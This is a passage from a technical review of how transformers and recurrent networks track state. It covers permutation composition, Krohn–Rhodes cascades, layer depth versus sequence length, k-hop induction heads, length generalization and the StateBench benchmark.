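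A transformer can do this at all positions in parallel. One layer counts the f's to give each r its sign, and the next adds up the signed r's. The second layer needs the first layer's output, but computing the state at one position doesn't require the state at an earlier one. Longer sequences require larger counts but not more layers.

Li and colleagues sketch this method in an appendix, but they describe the second quantity as a plain count of 3-cycles, which gives wrong answers. For example, the first six updates contain four r's, and 4 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, but the walker is back at 0 and the state is e.

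### From S3 to other solvable groups

The method splits S3 into two commutative parts, parity and the group of rotations {e, r, r²}. Other solvable groups may have more parts. For S4, the 24 orders of four objects, we first find the parity, then a count modulo 3, then two yes-or-no values. At each stage, the results so far determine what each update adds to the next count, just as the number of f's determines the sign of an r.

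With S5 the first stage works as before, but it leaves A5, from which we can't split off another count.

Many state-tracking tasks also have updates that we can't undo, such as overwriting a variable. The *Krohn–Rhodes theorem* from 1965 covers these too. It shows that a cascade of basic machines can simulate any machine with finitely many states. Each basic machine receives the input and the states of the machines before it. It is either a resettable memory, which holds the last value written to it, or a machine that composes the elements of a *simple* group, which is a group that we can't split any further. If the only groups needed are counters that wrap around at a prime number, the original machine is called solvable.

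Suppose a variable x can be 0, 1 or 2, and a program either sets it to a value or adds 1, wrapping from 2 back to 0. We need one counter and one memory. The counter tracks how many times the program has added 1, modulo 3. Whenever the program sets x to a value, the memory stores that value minus the current count. We can then find x at any moment by adding the current count to the stored number:

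| Statement | Count modulo 3 | Stored number | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| set x to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| add 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| add 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| set x to 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| add 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues build each simple machine in one transformer layer. For a counter, an attention head spreads its weight over many earlier positions, and the feedforward sublayer turns the result into a remainder. For a memory, a head puts its weight on the most recent write. They then stack the layers in the order of the cascade. Their Theorem 2 states that transformers can simulate every solvable machine at a depth that depends on the number of states |Q| but not on the sequence length T.

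The required network can be very large. Its depth is at most some constant times |Q|² log |Q|, and its feedforward width includes a term of roughly |Q| to the power 2^|Q|. For six states, that term exceeds 10^49, even though S3 needs only two counts. The width also grows in proportion to T, because the feedforward sublayer must compute the remainder for every possible count. A periodic function such as the sine would remove this growth, but ordinary transformers don't use one. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem guarantees that a cascade exists but doesn't give a quick way to find it.

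The number of states doesn't determine whether a machine's updates can be composed in a fixed number of layers. Liu and colleagues say the smallest non-solvable machine has 60 states, the number of elements in A5, but a machine that tracks one of five objects through even permutations has only five states, and its updates generate all of A5. Conversely, Liu and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that two layers are enough to track a walker between two walls, however many positions lie between them, if the network can also take maximums. Once the walker touches a wall, its earlier moves no longer matter, so the network finds the last contact and adds up the moves since then.

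### Four kinds of assignment

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to sort state-tracking problems into four levels. Each level includes the ones before it:

| Level | What the program may do | Example | Simple machine it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Give a variable a value once | `let x = 4` | A switch that can't be reset |
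| Aperiodic | Overwrite the value | `var x = 4`, later `x = 2` | A resettable memory |
| Soluble (solvable) | Compute the new value from the old one | `x = x + 5` | A counter that wraps around |
| General | Move values between variables | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | A simple group that isn't commutative, such as A5 |

The code lines are only a guide, because the level also depends on the number of variables. Swapping two variables back and forth amounts to tracking parity, and all swaps among four variables generate S4, which is solvable. Swaps reach the top level only with five or more variables. The paper's benchmark, StateBench, uses 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables at every level, so its "general" programs with 2 or 4 variables are technically solvable.

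The levels that a transformer can reach depend on how precisely it stores numbers. In the parity example from the previous section, an attention head gives the first token 1/(k+1) of its attention after k odd updates. If the network rounds this share to the nearest 1/1,024, then 35 and 36 odd updates both give 28/1,024, and the network can no longer distinguish the two counts. Using more bits only moves this failure to longer sequences, unless the number of bits grows with the sequence length.

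The paper combines earlier results with its own to place these idealized transformers:

| Attention | Precision | Problems it can solve at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (softmax) | Fixed number of bits | R-trivial ones |
| Ordinary (softmax) | Fixed, except while attention adds up its inputs | More than the r-trivial ones, but not all aperiodic ones |
| Ordinary (softmax) | Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | At most the solvable ones; nobody knows whether all of them |
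| All weight shared equally among the highest-scoring positions | Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | Exactly the solvable ones |

The last two rows assume that TC0 and NC1 differ. The first row depends on details of the arithmetic. For example, if the network adds floating-point numbers from left to right, fixed precision is enough for some aperiodic problems too.

Real transformers use a fixed number of bits, so for inputs of unlimited length they belong in one of the first two rows, where parity is already impossible. For 100 updates this limit hardly matters, because ordinary number formats are precise enough for small counts. Li and colleagues' PAA models find the parity of all 100 states.

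The proof for the last row also gives a number of layers. Each memory takes one layer and each counter takes eight, seven of which compute a remainder with the method from Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer. That makes 16 layers for S3 and 32 for S4. Unlike Liu and colleagues' construction, this one uses the same weights for every length. These layer counts are upper bounds, but they show that a depth independent of length isn't necessarily small. For 100 updates, a scan with one round per layer needs only seven layers.

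### What Liu and colleagues' transformers learned

These theorems show that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 machines. They used fresh random sequences of 100 updates, at most a million sequences in total. For every machine, a model of at least one depth correctly predicted more than 99% of the states in new sequences.

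Here are the results for seven groups. D8 describes a walker on a ring of four squares who can turn around. Q8, the quaternion group, also has eight elements, but we can't assemble it from smaller groups as directly as D8. The accuracies are the best of 20 runs:

| Group | Solvable | 2 layers | 3 layers | Fewest layers for 99%, best run | Fewest layers for 99%, median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
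| D8 | Yes | 98.0% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| S3 | Yes | 27.2% | 47.4% | 5 | 7 |
| Q8 | Yes | 49.2% | 59.6% | 6 | 13 |
| A4 | Yes | 35.4% | 49.1% | 10 | 15 |
| S4 | Yes | 17.6% | 22.0% | 13 | Not reached |
| A5 | No | 23.1% | 32.5% | 7 | 8 |
| S5 | No | 11.8% | 14.6% | 13 | 16 |

The depth needed in training doesn't depend simply on whether a group is solvable. A4 is a solvable subgroup of A5, yet it took three more layers than A5. Liu and colleagues note that larger groups provide more information per training label, which may have helped on A5. The sets of updates also differ in size, with two for S3 (r and f), three for A5 and eight for S5. All the sequences have the same length, so the table doesn't show whether the required depth grows with length.

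The result for D8 is the best evidence that transformers can learn to count instead of merging. To cover 100 updates in two layers by merging, a model would have to merge ten windows in each layer, which would require an enormous lookup table. Counting needs only the two steps used for S3, with a remainder modulo 4 instead of 3. Liu and colleagues also found attention heads that match their construction for the walker between two walls. Some heads spread their attention evenly to add up moves, and others attend to recent contacts with a wall. But for most machines, they did not try to determine which method the models had learned.

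### Why merge on S3 when counting would do?

Li and colleagues' models nevertheless used something like a scan on S3. Even the PAA models did so after finding the parity, which gives the sign of every r.

One possible reason is that these models had more layers than they needed, and the training loss is no lower for a model that reaches the answer in an earlier layer. But when Liu and colleagues limited the number of layers, their models still did not learn the two-layer method on S3. The best two-layer model got 27.2% of the states right, less than the 33.3% it could have reached by computing the parity and guessing among the states with that parity.

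Merrill and colleagues found a similar pattern with A4 × Z5, a solvable group with 60 elements that combines A4 with a count modulo 5. Their transformers needed more layers for longer sequences, although TC0 circuits can solve the problem. The researchers suggested that transformers either can't express a fixed-depth solution or have trouble learning one. The constructions described above make the first explanation less likely, though the one that uses the same weights for every length doesn't use ordinary attention.

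Other evidence also suggests that learning is the obstacle. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the median run needed 16 layers to reach 99% on parity alone, but only eight on A5. An exact count over 100 positions is apparently hard to learn, though easy to describe. The richer labels on A5 may account for part of the gap. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) reports a comparable case outside transformers. One type of state-space model, a network that carries a memory forward, failed to learn a solution that generalizes on non-commutative groups, which the paper attributes to learnability rather than to what the architecture can express.

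D8 may be easier to learn than S3 because it has more partial solutions that improve a model's predictions. On a ring of four squares, every step moves the walker between an odd and an even square, whichever way the walker is facing. A model can therefore learn to count turns and steps independently, each modulo 2. Together these counts narrow eight states down to two, and only the choice between those two requires the signs of the steps. On a ring of three squares, counting steps without their signs doesn't narrow down the states in this way. After learning the parity of the turns, a model has to get nearly all the signs and the sum right before its predictions improve much on long sequences.

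This explanation is untested, and it doesn't fully account for the PAA models, which have the parity early but still don't learn the signed count. *Sequential Group Composition* leaves open the question of when training favours such algebraic shortcuts over composing the elements in sequence or in parallel.

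## How many layers do n updates need?

A scan that performs one round per layer needs one more layer each time the number of updates doubles. The transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal trained on A5 needed about 4.8 more layers per doubling, so adding about five layers still doubled the number of updates they could handle. Composing permutations doesn't always require that many layers, because other researchers' models have handled similar numbers of updates with fewer.

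### Depth and width on A5

Merrill and Sabharwal used ordinary transformers, in which every layer has its own weights, and trained them on 100 million sequences to output the prefix product at every position. In one series, the models had vectors of 512 numbers and 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 or 24 layers. In the other, they had six layers and vectors of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 numbers. For each model, the researchers found the last position at which its accuracy was at least 95%. They then kept only the best run for each size and fitted two lines, where n is the number of updates:

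- depth = 4.8 · log2 n − 15.8, with r² = 0.93
- n = 7.2 · log2(width) − 41.7, with r² = 0.98

An r² of 1 would mean that every point lies exactly on the line. Solving the first equation for n gives these lengths:

| Layers, at width 512 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 23 | 36 | 55 | 85 | 132 | 203 | 313 |

The second equation gives these:

| Width, with 6 layers | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
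|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 9 | 16 | 23 | 30 |

Each extra layer lets the model handle about 16% more updates, while each doubling of the width adds about seven updates. If this trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of about 11,500 to handle 55 updates. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width, so this model would have about 250 times as many weights as the 12-layer model that handles the same number of updates.

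The width result comes from only four widths and sequences of at most about 30 updates. Merrill and Sabharwal's theory predicts that, at a fixed depth, width must grow faster than any power of n, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. The fitted line is consistent with this, since its width grows exponentially with n. But the prediction is about sequences of unlimited length, so data from such short sequences can't do much to confirm it.

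The models did not learn when Merrill and Sabharwal trained them on long sequences from the start. The researchers suspect that while a model still gets the early states wrong, the later positions mostly add noise to the training signal. So they began with sequences of two updates, then moved on to four, eight and so on. The first batch of runs stopped at 128 updates. The 24-layer models reached that limit, so the researchers ran a second batch with up to 512.

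The researchers also trained only three models at some depths but eight at 24 layers, and kept only the best run at each depth. The best of eight runs will usually beat the best of three, so the table may make the deepest models look better than they are. The lengths also show what training can achieve on a good attempt rather than what it usually achieves.

### Does a merge take 4.8 layers?

Merrill and Sabharwal compare the slope of 4.8 layers per doubling with the slope of 4 in their own construction, which needs 4 · log2 n + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up. They conclude that the trained models have learned a method of comparable efficiency, perhaps a slightly more wasteful one. This comparison leaves out the constants, which make a large difference at these lengths:

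| Updates | Scan with one round per layer | Fitted line | Merrill and Sabharwal's construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 5 | 6 | 25 |
| 55 | 6 | 12 | 29 |
| 100 | 7 | 16 | 33 |
| 313 | 9 | 24 | 41 |

The trained models use far fewer layers than the construction. If the line continued, they would still use fewer layers up to about 67 million updates. A 32-layer transformer can handle 64 updates according to the construction, but about 1,000 according to the line.

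The slope is also a poor guide to how many layers one merge takes. A six-layer model composes 23 updates, which is about 4.5 doublings, or 1.3 layers per doubling. If every merge took 4.8 layers, that model could complete only one and compose at most two updates. The next 18 layers add only 3.75 doublings. The line implies that a model with no layers could compose nearly ten updates, so the relationship must bend somewhere below six layers.

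Later merges in a scan are no harder to compute than earlier ones, because every round uses the same multiplication. But attention has to reach further back each time, which may be harder to learn. Deep networks may also be harder to train on this task, so that the best of a few runs falls further short of what the layers would allow. The accuracies can't distinguish between these explanations, but probing one of the 24-layer models could, by showing how many layers each doubling takes within a single network.

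### Why can some models do more with fewer layers?

By Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line, a transformer needs about 16 layers for 100 updates, and 12 layers are enough for only 55. But Li and colleagues' 12-layer models were almost always correct on sequences of 100 updates, even on S5. The points used to fit the line are typically less than two layers from it, so random variation probably doesn't explain a four-layer gap.

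Some differences between the two experiments make the gap harder to explain. Li and colleagues count a model as failing when its accuracy drops below 98%, which is stricter than the 95% used in the other experiment. S5 is also twice as large as A5, and Liu and colleagues' transformers needed 13 layers to learn S5 but only seven to learn A5.

Pretraining on text may help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also trained models from random weights. Their main model, Pythia-160M, is wider, with vectors of 768 numbers instead of 512. According to the width line, the extra width lets a six-layer model handle about four more updates.

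The remaining difference is in the training procedure. Li and colleagues trained on sequences of 100 updates from the beginning, which Merrill and Sabharwal found infeasible. Liu and colleagues also trained directly on 100 updates. Nobody has compared the two procedures on the same group with the same architecture, so we don't know which detail matters.

The choice of updates probably also helped in Liu and colleagues' experiment on A5. They drew every update from a set of three permutations, so there are only 81 possible runs of four updates, and the first layer could merge each run using a small lookup table. If the updates could be any of A5's 60 elements, there would be nearly 13 million possible runs of four.

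These are the results for permutations so far, with the number of layers divided by the number of doublings, log2 n:

| Experiment | Updates drawn from | Layers | Updates handled | Layers per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirosh and colleagues | S5 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, best run | Three elements of A5 | 7 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, fitted line | A5 | 6 | 23 | 1.3 |
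| Li and colleagues | S5 | 12 | 100 | 1.8 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, fitted line | A5 | 12 | 55 | 2.1 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, fitted line | A5 | 24 | 313 | 2.9 |

The experiments use different standards for success, so small differences between them mean little. But the shallowest model needed less than one layer per doubling, so it can't have merged only two windows per layer. The deepest models needed nearly three layers per doubling. This pattern would make sense if trained models use the first few layers well and later ones less well.

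Merrill and colleagues found the same dependence on length with a stricter test, in which a model had to get every state right in more than 90% of sequences. On both A5 and A4 × Z5, their transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. So did two state-space models, S4 (the architecture, not the permutation group) and Mamba, although they often needed fewer layers than the transformer. A recurrent network handled every length they tested with a single layer.

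So did IDS4, a modified version of the S4 architecture in which each input selects the matrix that updates the memory. One IDS4 layer multiplies these matrices along the sequence, which a computer can do with a scan. The scan still takes a logarithmic number of rounds, but they all happen inside the layer. Layer counts are therefore comparable only between networks whose layers perform the same kind of computation.

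### A task where each layer doubles the reach

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied the *k-hop induction heads* task, in which the number of steps a model could follow doubled with each extra layer. The model reads a string of letters and starts at the last one. In each hop, it finds the previous occurrence of its current letter and moves to the letter just after that occurrence. After k hops, it has to name the letter it has reached.

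In the string baebcabebdea, for example, we start at the final a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c.

The k hops can be merged instead of followed one at a time. Suppose every position stores where one hop from it leads. If each position then copies what is stored at its destination, it has the result of two hops. Repeating this gives four hops, then eight. Two layers are enough to find the first hop at every position, and each later layer doubles the number of hops.

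Sanford and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on random strings of four letters, with k between 0 and 16. The number k came first in the input, which had 100 tokens in total. These are the largest values of k up to which the models did well:

| Layers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hops | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The two-layer model's error rate was at least 10% for every number of hops above one, while the three-layer model's stayed below 1% for one and two hops. The tests stopped at sixteen hops, so the six-layer model might have handled more.

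The researchers say these thresholds match their theorem, which gives a depth of log2 k + 2 with the logarithm rounded down. But this formula would allow seven hops with four layers, and the trained four-layer model did well only up to four hops. Rounding the logarithm up fits the results better, and the doubling method also requires it.

The match with doubling is much cleaner here than on A5, and a likely reason is that attention can do the whole merge. To combine two window products, a transformer has to fetch one of them and then multiply, whereas in the hopping task it only has to fetch the stored destination. Each position holds one entry of the "one hop" map, much like the digit strings for permutations, and attention looks up all the entries at the same time.

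The attention patterns also suggest doubling. A six-layer model that doubles should attend to positions 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops away in layers 2 to 6. The first lookup finds a single hop, and each of the other four doubles the number of hops covered. In the six-layer model, on one string with k = 16, Sanford and colleagues picked out heads that attended mostly 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away. The four-layer model followed the expected pattern on four-hop questions, with heads that attended one hop away in layers 2 and 3 and two hops away in layer 4. On 16-hop questions, it got 61% of its answers wrong and showed no clear pattern after layer 2.

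These comparisons use ten strings per task, and they show where the heads attend, not what they copy. One head in the last layer of the six-layer model attended one, three, five or seven hops back depending on k, so the model doesn't run the same procedure for every question.

Sanford and colleagues also doubled the width of the vectors and the number of heads, which helped about as much as one extra layer. But a wide five-layer model has almost 4 million parameters, compared with 1.2 million for a narrow six-layer one. They caution that width may help more in this experiment than elsewhere, because even the narrow models had vectors of 128 numbers for an input of only 100 tokens. A model could collect much of the string at one position and leave the rest of the work to the feedforward sublayer. The hops are also short, because the strings are random and use only four letters. Each hop moves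 back three places on average, so 16 hops cover only about half of the string.

Models that could use doubling don't necessarily do so. When Sanford and colleagues trained on only 1,000 strings, the six-layer model did much better than the four-layer one on three-hop questions. Its attention suggests it took the three hops one at a time, in layers 4, 5 and 6. Extra layers can therefore help by letting a model use a slower method that is easier to learn from little data.

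### Following references and moving boxes

Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, prove a lower bound on the number of layers a transformer needs to track objects in text. They draw an arrow from each state to every later state computed directly from it. If the longest chain has n arrows, the transformer needs at least log2(n + 1) layers, rounded up.

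The proof assumes that in the first layer a position can reach only states one link away, so each later layer can at most double the distance. This assumption rules out merging three windows at once, but real transformers don't always satisfy it. In Tirosh and colleagues' experiment, getting from the first prefix product to the sixth takes five links, so the formula requires three layers, but the model did it in two. The result is therefore a minimum for one family of methods, not for transformers in general.

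Fagnou and colleagues tested their formula on two tasks. In the first, each input has 16 blocks of eight numbers. Every number after the first block points to a position in the previous block, and for each number the model has to list all the positions on the chain that starts there. The longest chains have 15 links, so the formula gives four layers.

The second task describes items in boxes, then up to 31 operations such as "Move the contents of Box H to Box F". The model has to list the final contents of all the boxes. For a chain of 31 links, the formula gives five layers. The accuracies were:

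| Layers | Chains of references | All boxes correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | not tested |
| 2 | 77.6% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 97.0% |

Fagnou and colleagues see this as confirmation of their thresholds. That is reasonable for the chains of references, although the model needed a fifth layer to succeed every time. The boxes are a weaker test. The researchers chose the number of operations so that short examples were common, and roughly 80% had 15 or fewer. Many operations also involve boxes unrelated to a given item, so that item's chain is shorter than the list of operations. The model also has to work out what each sentence means before it can track anything, which the researchers say takes a separate layer. If many examples contained chains of 31 links, five layers would leave too few for the tracking.

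Fagnou and colleagues then changed what a layer can do. An ordinary attention layer multiplies the stored vectors V by a table of attention weights A. The product A²V follows two references in a row, A³V follows three, and so on. Their modified layer, called ChaCAL, computes a weighted sum of all of these,

(1 − γ)(A + γA² + γ²A³ + …)V,

with γ = 0.9. The sum has a closed form, (1 − γ)A(I − γA)⁻¹V, so the layer doesn't have to compute the powers one by one. A single modified layer solved the chains of references perfectly. On the boxes, one ordinary layer followed by one modified layer got 99.1% right, more than five ordinary layers did.

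This works because following references uses the same table A at every step. The calculation is linear, and Fagnou and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what it can express. Composing permutations requires a multiplication at each step, which a weighted sum of the original vectors does not provide.

### Merging paths in a graph

Deciding whether a path connects two points of a graph is a similar problem, but each merge is more complicated. A permutation sends each place to exactly one place, so when we merge two windows we only need to look up one intermediate place. In a graph, a path from i to j might pass through any point in between.

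Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers can nevertheless solve this problem by doubling. Let B_l(i, j) be true if there is a path of at most 2^l steps from i to j. Then

B_(l+1)(i, j) is true if some point k has both B_l(i, k) and B_l(k, j) true.

Each doubling takes two layers. The first checks every combination of i, k and j, and the second checks whether any k succeeded. Including the layers that set up the calculation and read out the answer, a graph of n points takes 2 · log2 n + 18 layers, again rounding the logarithm up, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 are enough for about 2.1 billion.

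Few layers are needed to reach the second limit, which Merrill and Sabharwal describe as practically unbounded, but the construction also needs n³ padding tokens, one for every combination of i, k and j. That is more than two million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion points.

The search models in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* seem to merge whole sets of reachable points. This takes far fewer tokens, but the vectors have to be large enough to represent the sets.

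Sanford and colleagues prove that transformers can find the connected parts of a graph with a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the largest distance between two connected points, so the number of points doesn't necessarily determine the depth. The length of the vectors can grow as any fixed power of the graph's size, however small. A network of a million points, each within six steps of every other, might therefore need fewer layers than a chain of a thousand.

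### Is the logarithm a minimum?

For graphs and k-hop questions, transformers probably can't do much better than logarithmic depth unless they are very wide. Sanford and colleagues show that a network of computers exchanging messages can simulate each transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds. Researchers in distributed computing widely believe that if each computer can hold only a small part of the input, such a network needs on the order of log N rounds to tell a single ring of N points from two rings of N/2. If so, the depth a transformer needs to answer k-hop questions grows at least in proportion to log k. This result applies when k grows as a power of the input length and the vector length times the number of heads grows more slowly than k.

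We can't transfer this result to permutations of five objects. If TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured, no fixed number of layers is enough for them. But this doesn't imply that the number of layers must grow as fast as log n, and it doesn't have to if the width can grow too. A lookup table with 60³ = 216,000 entries can merge three windows of A5 updates at once, so a network with that table could compose 216,000 updates in 12 layers, whereas merging in pairs takes 18. If the table can keep growing in proportion to the number of updates, each layer can merge more windows, and the number of layers grows slightly more slowly than log n.

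Tables like this soon become impractical. *Sequential Group Composition* studies networks without attention that have a single hidden layer and so multiply all the elements at once. Its construction for multiplying k elements exactly needs a hidden layer whose size grows exponentially with k, and exponential growth is provably unavoidable in general. For eight shuffles of three cups, the construction uses 1,181,952 hidden units, not many fewer than the 6^8 = 1,679,616 entries of a complete lookup table. If the network merges neighbours in pairs instead, each of the seven products takes 108 units, for a total of 756 units across three hidden layers.

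The researchers tested the wide version by training 2,205 networks on commutative groups, varying group size, the number of hidden units and sequence length. The width needed for near-perfect learning grew with length roughly as the theory predicts, although somewhat narrower networks often came close with partial solutions. They did not run the same experiment on the deep version, so they leave open whether training would produce weights that merge in pairs.

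## Does the learned method hold on longer sequences, and do more layers help?

A transformer that has learned to compose 100 permutations usually starts to fail on sequences slightly longer than that. More layers should help, because a scan needs one more round each time the sequence doubles in length. But transformers also fail at lengths they have enough layers to handle, so depth is only part of the problem. Networks that apply the same learned step throughout the sequence do much better on longer sequences.

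### What an eighth round would need

Seven rounds of doubling cover 128 updates. In a sequence of 200, the states up to s_127 are complete, but position 128 holds the product of a1 to a128, which leaves out a0. With random updates, an exact scan with seven rounds would get the first 128 states right and do no better than chance on the rest.

Sequences of more than 128 updates require an eighth round, which the model doesn't need when it trains on 100 updates. This round takes another layer, in which a head has to find the position 128 places back, a distance that doesn't exist in a sequence of 100. The layer also has to multiply permutations with its own weights, because ordinary transformers don't share weights between layers. A 12-layer model may have five layers left after round 7, but they haven't been trained to do this.

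The model may get even the states from s_100 to s_127 wrong. If it merges fixed blocks, then at position 127 it needs the product from position 63, which is 64 places back. In training, it never had to retrieve that product from more than 36 places back. GPT-2 also learns a separate vector for each position, so a model trained from scratch on 100 updates has no trained vectors for later positions.

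Researchers have more direct evidence on the need for layers than on distances or shared weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's deeper models handled longer sequences on A5, but each was a new model trained on long sequences, so this doesn't show that adding a layer to a trained model would help.

### Enough layers, but the wrong lengths

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much data different networks need as sequences get longer. They trained six-layer transformers similar to GPT-2 on S5 and on modular addition, where the state is a running sum that wraps around at some number. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs predicted new sequences almost perfectly. They used more than 200,000 training runs in total.

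These are the numbers of training sequences needed for modular addition when the model outputs the state at every position:

| Longest sequence | Transformer, parity, mixed lengths | LSTM, parity, mixed lengths | Transformer, modulo 5, longest only | LSTM, modulo 5, longest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 4 | 528 | 95 |
| 10 | 313 | 4 | 3,900 | 70 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2 | 9,200 | 39 |
| 30 | 11,700 | 2 | 20,800 | 31 |

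As training sequences get longer, the transformer needs more of them, while the LSTM tends to need fewer because each one contains more examples of the same update step.

Mixing lengths makes this much worse for the transformer. For sums modulo 5, it needed 9,200 sequences when all had length 20, but 2 million when the lengths ranged from 2 to 20. Only one in 19 of the mixed sequences has the full length, so about 175,000 of them would include 9,200 long ones. The transformer needed about 11 times that many. Part of this gap may come from the limit of 250,000 training steps, which gives the model less practice on long sequences when they are rare.

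Ebrahimi and colleagues also compare one model for all lengths with a separate model for each length. If N_n is the number of sequences needed for length n alone, and N_joint the number needed for all lengths up to L together, their *sharing factor* is

κ = (N_2 + N_3 + … + N_L) / N_joint.

A factor well above 1 means training at one length helps with the others. For sums modulo 5 up to length 10, the transformer's factor was about 1 or lower in every training format. The LSTM and another recurrent network had factors far above 1, except when they had to read the whole sequence before writing out the sums. The pattern was similar on S5 and for transformers modelled on Llama 3 and Pythia.

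The researchers conclude that transformers learn largely separate solutions for different lengths. This is hard to infer when the model outputs a state at every position, because attention can't look ahead, so the model processes the first five updates of a long sequence exactly like a sequence of five. A model that gets every state right at length 10 also solves all shorter lengths. In this format, a low factor may partly reflect how rare long sequences are in the mixture.

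The lowest factor, 0.28, came from transformers that read the whole sequence first and then wrote out all the running sums. At that factor, if separate models for each length needed 9,000 sequences in total, a single model trained on all the lengths would need about 32,000. Each sum takes only one addition to the previous sum, so a lack of layers can't be the problem. But in a sequence of length n, the next number to add is about n places back, so the model has to attend a different distance back for each length. That could explain why training on several lengths at once takes so many more sequences.

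The transformers did no better than chance in any format on sums twice as long as those in training. The LSTM was nearly always perfect at that length when it output a state at every position, except in some cases with large moduli.

Six-layer transformers trained on sums modulo 5 up to length 10 failed at length 20, but the same architecture solved length 20 when its training included that length. Depth therefore can't fully explain the failure. However, a model can add numbers by counting, so this result doesn't show how a learned scan fails.

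### Up to 64,000 assignments

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests much longer sequences with StateBench, its benchmark of programs at four levels of difficulty. The researchers trained six kinds of network, each with 275 million parameters, on programs with 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on programs with up to 64,000 assignments.

The main alternative to the transformer was Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a recurrent network whose memory is a matrix. For each input, the network multiplies its memory by I − βkkᵀ, apart from a scaling factor, and then adds new content. The number β and the unit vector k depend on the input. If β can be as large as 2, the network can swap two entries exactly by using β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the same k replaces both entries with their average, which erases the difference between them.

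| Network | Values set once or overwritten | New value computed from the old one | Variables swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position encoding | Worse as soon as programs exceed the training length | Fails beyond the training length | Doesn't fully learn even the training lengths |
| Transformer with rotary position encoding | Good up to roughly 10 times the training length | Fails beyond the training length | Doesn't fully learn even the training lengths |
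| GDN, β up to 1 | Perfect | Perfect | Learns the training lengths, then gets worse immediately |
| GDN, β up to 2 | Perfect | Perfect | Good up to roughly 10 times the training length |

Networks that combined GDN with attention behaved much like GDN alone. Rotary position encoding, which represents position through relative distances, helps transformers on the two easiest levels. On these levels, the longest chain of dependent assignments has length 0, so the model only has to find the right assignment to each variable. This improvement fits the idea that transformers fail on longer inputs partly because they can't locate the right positions.

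In the median program with swaps, 75% of the steps are ones where changing a value could affect the final result, compared with 8% on the two easiest levels. The transformers didn't fully learn these programs even at the training lengths, so we can't tell from their results whether a learned scan would work on longer ones. Too little depth may be one reason they fell short, since 256 updates would take about 23 layers by Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line for A5.

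The success of GDN with β up to 1 on the third level is surprising, because an earlier proof shows that such a network can't track parity with exact arithmetic. However, the StateBench researchers show that rounding can make parity possible. In their example, the computer rounds each product to two decimal places, so one update changes the memory from (0.12, 0.15) to (0.11, 0.16) and the next changes it back. They don't show that the trained networks rely on rounding.

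#### Open and frontier models

The researchers also tested two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models trained on ordinary text, one of them a hybrid with GDN layers. Each model chose among five possible final states, and the researchers reported its best result across six ways of writing the programs. Both models did well when each variable had only one value, and reached about 90% when programs overwrote values. On programs with swaps, they performed at chance at every length.

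Since this includes very short programs, a lack of layers is unlikely to be the main cause. The wording also had a large effect. Small models were almost perfect on the easiest level when the programs described "magic numbers" hidden in text, but near chance when the same programs described spreadsheet cells.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, had to produce the final state themselves. They did well on the two easiest levels, but their scores on the two hardest fell to chance at input lengths somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The benchmark's programs with swaps have medians of 49 assignments and 1,250 tokens, so 10,000 tokens correspond to roughly 400 assignments. These reasoning models can write out intermediate states, so their scores don't measure how many updates they can compose in a single pass.

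### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer uses the same weights in every pass, so it only has to learn the merge once. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, about log2 n passes are enough for n updates.

Mozer and colleagues argue that looping doesn't allow a model to track a state indefinitely. If each state depends on the previous one in an arbitrary way, each new state still has to appear in a higher layer than the last, whether that layer is new or repeated, so the model eventually runs out of passes.

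This argument is too strong for permutations. A scan completes s_4, s_5, s_6 and s_7 in the same round, although each depends on the one before. The argument holds when updates have no compact combined form. Mozer and colleagues cite Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem but object that it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a model can learn them.

The two claims also concern different goals, so both can be true. Merrill and Sabharwal choose the number of passes after they know the length, and they need 7 for 100 updates and 20 for a million. Mozer and colleagues want a model that can follow an endless stream, for which any fixed number of passes is eventually too small. But at practical lengths, it matters a great deal whether the state moves up a layer with every update or only each time the number of updates doubles.

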